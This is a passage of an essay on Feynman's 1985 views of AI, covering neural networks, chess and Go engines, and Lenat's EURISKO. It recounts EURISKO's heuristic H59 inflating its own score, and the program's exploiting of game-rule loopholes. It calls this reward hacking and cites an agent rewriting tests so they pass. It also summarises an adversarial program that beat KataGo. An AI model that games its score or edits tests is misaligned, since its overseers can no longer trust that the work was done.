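If Mjolsness remembers correctly, Feynman had expected training to succeed where definite procedures had failed. His dream of raising a network like a child was a plan for artificial intelligence in general. Gerald Sussman, the visiting AI researcher from MIT, thought it was naive and a return to ideas from around 1960 that hadn't worked out. Feynman replied that Sussman's "problem is he knows too much", meaning, in effect, that he was too expert to see that progress would come from somewhere else.

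Mjolsness was writing more than 35 years later and warns that he is relying on "decades-old fallible memory". He had been a doctoral student of John Hopfield, so he belonged to the neural network side. Feynman didn't mention the plan in his recorded answers from September. In Tokyo he came closer to the subject, but said only that a computer couldn't put a name to a face, even if it had seen many faces and somebody had tried to teach it.

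Sussman had good reasons for his doubts. The early networks that people knew how to train had a single layer of adjustable connections. Such a network cannot learn some simple rules, such as answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on. Adding layers removes that limit but makes it hard to tell which connections caused a mistake. Backpropagation solves this problem by working backwards from the error in the output to calculate how much each connection contributed. It became widely known only in 1986, the year after the lecture.

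Even then, most computer vision researchers were not convinced until 2012, when a network called AlexNet won a contest to name the objects in photographs. With five guesses per photograph, it was wrong about 15% of the time, against 26% for the runner-up. AlexNet had about 60 million adjustable connection strengths, so Feynman had also been right to complain in 1959 about the shortage of parts.

Mjolsness thinks symbolic methods could return in combination with networks, but he concludes that Feynman now looks to have had "the decisive advantage" in the argument. That conclusion seems right about training, but the idea of raising the network like a child has less support. Mjolsness notes that the order of the lessons may matter less than having a good collection of them.

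### Chess and Go

Feynman thought chess players and fingerprint clerks had the same ability to "catch on to the patterns rapidly", and he said nobody knew how to make a machine do that.

Feynman told the Tokyo audience that chess machines could already beat almost everybody in the room by searching through millions of alternatives. A master looks at only thirty or forty positions before choosing a move, because he recognises patterns. Feynman explained that Go programs were weak because each position allows too many moves for the machine to search deeply.

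A typical chess position allows about 35 moves, so looking four moves ahead, two for each side, means checking about 35<sup>4</sup>, or 1.5 million, positions. A Go position allows about 250 moves, so the same search means checking about 250<sup>4</sup>, or nearly 4 billion. Go positions are also harder to score, because counting pieces helps little when all the stones are alike and their value depends on the pattern they form.

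In September Feynman expected machines to become the best chess players someday, although the transcripts differ on how firmly he said so. Twelve years later, in 1997, IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½. Veisdal notes that Kasparov disputed the result and accused IBM's team of intervening, but in 2006 another program, Deep Fritz, beat the next undisputed champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2. Deep Blue was the kind of machine Feynman had described. It examined around 200 million positions a second and scored them by rules its designers had largely worked out by hand.

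That approach did not work for Go. Feynman had told his listeners in Tokyo to "Make a machine to play Go effectively", and the London company DeepMind did so with AlphaGo, which beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by 4 games to 1 in March 2016. One of AlphaGo's neural networks suggested promising moves, having first learned to predict the moves of strong human players. A second network estimated who would win from a given position. The program still searched, but the networks let it ignore most of the possibilities. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo had evaluated thousands of times fewer positions than Deep Blue did against Kasparov.

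AlphaZero, a 2017 successor to AlphaGo, learned Go and chess by playing against itself, without using human games. At chess it beat Stockfish, then one of the strongest programs. It examined tens of thousands of positions per second, about a thousandth as many as Stockfish but still far more than any human master.

Mjolsness recalls that Feynman thought experiments should decide whether brute force or experts' rules of thumb would work better in chess. The best programs now combine search with patterns they have learned, so Feynman's contrast between machines that search and masters who see patterns no longer holds. Stockfish added a neural network for scoring positions in 2020, and a version released in 2024 removed the last scoring rules written by people.

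A network can even play chess well without searching. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*, trained one on 10 million games, using Stockfish's estimates of how good each possible move was. The network rates the available moves and plays the one it rates highest, without working out any replies. In fast online games against people, it reached a grandmaster-level rating of 2895. But Stockfish produced its estimates by searching, so the network still relied on search for its training.

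Machines can also misread a pattern that people find easy. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes a program trained to find weaknesses in KataGo, one of the strongest Go programs. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo. Its main trick was to lure KataGo into forming a large ring of stones and then slowly surround the ring. KataGo didn't respond to the danger until it was too late. The attacking program was otherwise poor at Go and lost to ordinary amateurs. One of the researchers, Kellin Pelrine, a good amateur player, learned the trick and used it to win 14 out of 15 games against a top program without computer help.

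## Whether computers can discover things by themselves

When asked whether computers can discover new ideas by themselves, Feynman replied that it depended on what "themselves" meant. He said programs could already prove theorems in geometry because people had turned the search for a proof into a definite procedure. He called this an elaborate and dumb way to do proofs, but one that worked.

Feynman didn't name a program. In 1978, the Chinese mathematician Wu Wen-tsün published one method that fits his description. It replaces points with coordinates, so that a theorem becomes algebra, which the file clerk can do without knowing any geometry. For example, if one side of a triangle is the diameter of a circle and the opposite corner lies on the circle, the angle at that corner is a right angle. If the ends of the diameter are at (−1, 0) and (1, 0) and the corner is at (*x*, *y*), then *x*<sup>2</sup>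 + *y*<sup>2</sup> = 1, because the corner is on the circle. The angle is right if (*x* + 1)(*x* − 1) + *y*<sup>2</sup> = 0. Multiplying out the left side gives *x*<sup>2</sup> + *y*<sup>2</sup> − 1, which is 0 by the first equation.

Few people would say that a clerk who follows a given procedure has discovered anything. Feynman then considered a harder case, in which the machine gets no procedure, only heuristics such as trying an analogy or an extreme case. He thought Douglas Lenat had made the most progress with this approach.

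### From AM to EURISKO

Lenat's first discovery program, AM (for Automated Mathematician), started in the 1970s with 115 concepts from set theory, a few hundred heuristics and no particular goal. In *The Nature of Heuristics*, Lenat (1982) explains how one heuristic leads to prime numbers. The heuristic is to take a function, pick out its most extreme results and ask what produces them. If the function lists a number's divisors, an extreme result is a very short list. Only 1 has a single divisor, the numbers with exactly two are the primes, and those with three, such as 4, 9 and 25, are all squares of primes.

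AM also reached arithmetic and Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes. Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, reports that the share of AM's concepts that were good later fell from 62.5% to less than 10%, and that it began defining things like numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat concluded that AM's heuristics suited sets but not the subjects it had moved on to. He built EURISKO to find new heuristics as well as new concepts.

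That took years, and Lenat learned from the difficulty why AM had worked. AM made new concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and such pieces often happen to define useful mathematics. In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat writes that AM's success now looked "much more like a fluke". Heuristics took up far more code, and altering them the same way almost always produced rubbish. He solved this by breaking each heuristic into many small parts, averaging three lines of code instead of sixty.

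### How EURISKO learned

EURISKO stores each concept as something like a card in the filing cabinet, with labelled lines called slots. The card for the energy gun, a weapon in the war game, has slots for what kind of thing it is, who created the card and how useful the gun is. The last slot, called Worth, can go up to 1,000. The energy gun's Worth started at 500 and fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that a ship could carry enough armour to be safe from the gun. A separate slot, MyWorth, rates how useful the card has been to the program. This rating fell from 500 to 400 when a search for analogies between the energy gun and other weapons failed.

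Heuristics have cards too, so one heuristic can alter another. In one case, EURISKO applied a rule that successful heuristics are worth generalising and replaced an "and" with an "or" in the conditions of a heuristic called H12. It then considered the new version much more often than the original, but the new version was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted it and wrote several rules that would have prevented the mistake. One of them, never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions, became permanent.

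The program also has to decide which heuristics deserve credit for a good result, a problem known as credit assignment. As Feynman described it, the program raises the score of a heuristic that leads to a better navy, and tries the higher-scoring heuristics first. Lenat's paper mentions some factors in the score, such as wasting little computer time, but gives no formula. Derek Sleeman (1983), a computer scientist who had heard Lenat speak that May, asked him about this in a message headed *EURISKO*, calling it "clearly critical for your system".

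### One round of fleet design

The game was Traveller's Trillion Credit Squadron, in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of up to 100 spaceships. A ship has about 50 features with roughly ten choices for each, which makes 10<sup>50</sup> possible designs for a single ship, far too many to try them all.

Lenat typed in 146 concepts from the game and a starting fleet of twenty large ships, each with one enormous gun. In a simplified round with invented details, EURISKO gives the ships thicker armour, which makes them slower, and checks that the new fleet is legal. It then simulates a battle against the old fleet, which takes between 2 and 30 minutes, and the new fleet wins. Either the armour or the lower speed could be the reason, so EURISKO looks through its records of earlier battles. If they don't show which, it designs one fleet with thick armour at the old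 speed and another with thin armour at the lower speed, and simulates a battle between them. The thickly armoured fleet wins, so EURISKO keeps the rule "prefer thicker armour" and uses it to guide the next change.

EURISKO made some of its discoveries by accident. In one simulated battle, the only survivor on the losing side was a lifeboat so small and agile that nothing could hit it. EURISKO made such a boat a standard part of its fleet, then searched for a ship that could destroy one, in case an opponent had the same idea.

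### Feynman's story and the record

Feynman said that Lenat won the first year with one huge battleship carrying all the armour, and the next year with 100,000 little boats carrying one gun each. The organisers did not let him play a third time.

Lenat did win twice, but the first fleet had 96 ships. A hobbyist's blog post, *Note to Self* (2025), lists them all. Seventy-five were slow, heavily armoured ships built from hollowed-out asteroids. Most of the other players had brought about twenty big ships with one huge gun each. Feynman was right about the armour, but his battleship looks more like the fleets that lost. In a typical battle EURISKO lost more ships than its opponent in every exchange of fire, but it had started with so many more that after four exchanges it had 46 left and the opponent had one.

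The organisers changed the rules for 1982. According to Lenat, most of the new fleet's ships were very fast and had no armour. That is closer to Feynman's little boats, but his figure of 100,000 can't be right if the limit was still near 100. *Note to Self* gives no list for 1982 because its author could not find one.

Lenat's own story also changed. The version he told Gladwell (2009), in *How David Beats Goliath*, differs from his paper on nearly every point:

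| | Feynman in 1985 | Lenat in 1983 | Gladwell in 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 fleet | One huge armoured battleship | 96 ships, mostly slow and heavily armoured | An "astronomical number" of small ships with no defence |
| 1982 fleet | 100,000 small boats | Mostly fast, unarmoured ships | Ships that sank themselves when damaged |
| Computing | 50 machines, at night | 1,300 hours of machine time | 100 machines, ten hours a night for about a month |

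Lenat's 1982 paper is the best guide. By the time he wrote it, a gaming magazine had already printed the complete design of the first fleet. The paper's figure of 1,300 hours of computing also fits Johnson's report of some 10,000 simulated battles, since it would allow about eight minutes for each. Gladwell's figures come to around 30,000 hours.

Feynman was nearly right about the third year. Lenat told Johnson that he didn't enter because the organisers had threatened to end the tournaments if he entered and won again.

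### How much of the win was EURISKO's

According to the 1983 paper, Lenat went through EURISKO's results every morning, deleted the heuristics he thought were wrong and rewarded those he understood and liked. This contradicts Gladwell's claim that Lenat gave the program no advice and did not steer it. Lenat gave himself 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, adding that "neither party could have won alone". He also said the program had come up with all the innovative designs.

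The win may not have needed a program like EURISKO. Second place in 1981 went to a similar but less extreme fleet, and nothing suggests that its owner had an AI program. The win was also not quite a national championship. *Note to Self* counts three Trillion Credit Squadron tournaments that year, with three different winners and no play-off.

Perhaps anyone who could simulate thousands of battles would have found the same weaknesses in the rules. The game's designers had also used a computer, but their model, which recommended about twenty giants, used linear programming to find the best mix under fixed formulas. Running Lenat's battle simulator with random changes and no heuristics would test this. Lenat reports a similar comparison for the simulated evolution of animals, where random mutations led almost nowhere and heuristics brought rapid progress, but the paper has no such comparison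 for the fleets.

Other researchers could not run the test for him. A programmer who writes as White_Flame says Lenat guarded the source code closely and later said he had kept no copy. Tom Dietterich, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, had already called AM a "methodological failure" because nobody did follow-up studies to learn why it succeeded and failed, and the same complaint applies to EURISKO.

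White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO (+Traveller?) found in public archives* that the code turned up in November 2023, after Lenat's death unlocked his files in an archive of old Stanford computer data. Another programmer, seveno4, gives instructions in *EURISKO* for running it on a modern computer. According to *eurisko lives*, a thread on a Traveller players' forum, the people working on the code had promised to release the game material later. Rerunning the fleet design without anyone weeding out the bad heuristics each morning would be a good way to test whether EURISKO deserved 40% of the credit.

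### The two faults

Feynman had heard Lenat give a talk about EURISKO, and he retold two of the faults Lenat complained about. The first is hard to make out because *Richard Feynman's Lecture on Artificial Intelligence* is garbled at this point. Lenat apparently came in one morning and found that the program had wasted the night because it had made up a rule to ignore other rules.

The most likely match in Lenat's paper for the fault Feynman describes is a heuristic that called for deleting all machine-made heuristics. Just before describing the fault, Feynman mentions that each heuristic had a label showing whether Lenat or the machine had written it, a detail that matters only if the faulty rule treated the two kinds differently. But in Feynman's version Lenat had to fix the fault, whereas in the paper it fixed itself, because the rule was machine-made and was among the first that EURISKO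 deleted. Johnson describes another fault, a heuristic that kept triggering itself in an endless loop, which could also waste a night. Feynman may have combined the two.

The second fault is easier to identify. One of the first heuristics that EURISKO produced, H59, rose to a Worth of 999. Lenat was excited until he saw that H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture got a high rating. Feynman calls it number 693, but the score and the trick are the same, so he probably misremembered the number.

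Suppose, with invented figures, that a heuristic gains 10 points for every good conjecture it helped to find, and that a night's run produces 50 of them. A useful heuristic that contributed to five gains 50 points. H59 gains 500 points because it is credited with all 50 conjectures, although it contributed to none of them.

Lenat found this kind of fault particularly hard to prevent because the heuristics could change any of EURISKO's code, including any safeguard he added. He finally put a small part of the program where the rest could not modify it.

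Feynman thought that both faults showed intelligence. An intelligent machine, he said, would find "all kinds of crazy ways of avoiding labor", and these were its necessary weaknesses. The joke doesn't fit H59, which had no labour to avoid. EURISKO tried many altered rules and kept those with high scores, so it was bound to keep any rule that raised its own score. A much less intelligent program with the same scoring system would have kept it too. On this view the weakness was in the scoring, and Lenat's remedy was to protect the scoring system.

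Protecting the score stops a program from rewriting it, but the program can still earn a high score in a way nobody intended. EURISKO was very good at this. Under the 1981 rules, a hit on a ship's crew cut their number to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 99 would fall to 10. EURISKO designed ships that needed a crew of 99 and gave them 101, so the first hit left 100 and did no harm. Lenat admitted that such finds were loopholes and had little to do with real naval design, but he was happy with them because he wanted to win. The organisers wanted sensible fleets, so they changed the rules.

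So Feynman was partly right, though "necessary" is too strong. A program that can find solutions nobody thought of will also find unwanted ones, unless the score measures exactly what people want.

AI researchers now call this reward hacking, which means getting a high score by exploiting how the score is computed instead of doing the intended task. For example, an AI agent that is supposed to make a program pass its tests may rewrite the tests.

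Feynman also took EURISKO's faults as a sign that "we are getting close to intelligent machines". If he meant within a few years, he was wrong, and EURISKO was a poor sign. By the time of the lecture, Lenat had moved on to Cyc, an attempt to write down common-sense knowledge for computers by hand. White_Flame says Cyc was originally supposed to supply EURISKO with knowledge.

### Discoveries outside the war game

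Mathematics was one of EURISKO's weaker subjects. In about 500 hours it considered a thousand new concepts and found 200 interesting ones, but no powerful new heuristics for set theory or number theory. Lenat suspected this was because too many great minds had already studied these fields. He advised anyone building a discovery program to choose a field that people had hardly explored.

Designing three-dimensional computer chips was a much newer field, and EURISKO did better there. It generated possible devices, worked out what each one did and looked for useful ones. According to Lenat, about one in 500 plausible candidates was useful. One of them works as a NAND gate, the part Feynman described in Tokyo, and at the same time computes OR, which gives 1 if at least one input is 1. EURISKO had human help here too. James Gibbons, a chip expert at Stanford, decided early on that the program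 was working at too fine a level of detail, and Lenat switched it to a coarser one. Not every find was practical. Johnson mentions a memory cell that would work best, in Lenat's words, "on the surface of a Mobius strip", a loop with a half-twist.

Computers could arguably already discover things by themselves in 1985, if "by themselves" means without a procedure from people. Nobody had given EURISKO a procedure for designing a winning fleet. But EURISKO is a poor example if the phrase means without help, because Lenat judged its work every morning.

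Discovering things by itself could also mean that a computer chooses what to work on. Douglas Lenat's program AM picked its own topics, using his rules about what is interesting, and ended up studying numbers that don't exist.
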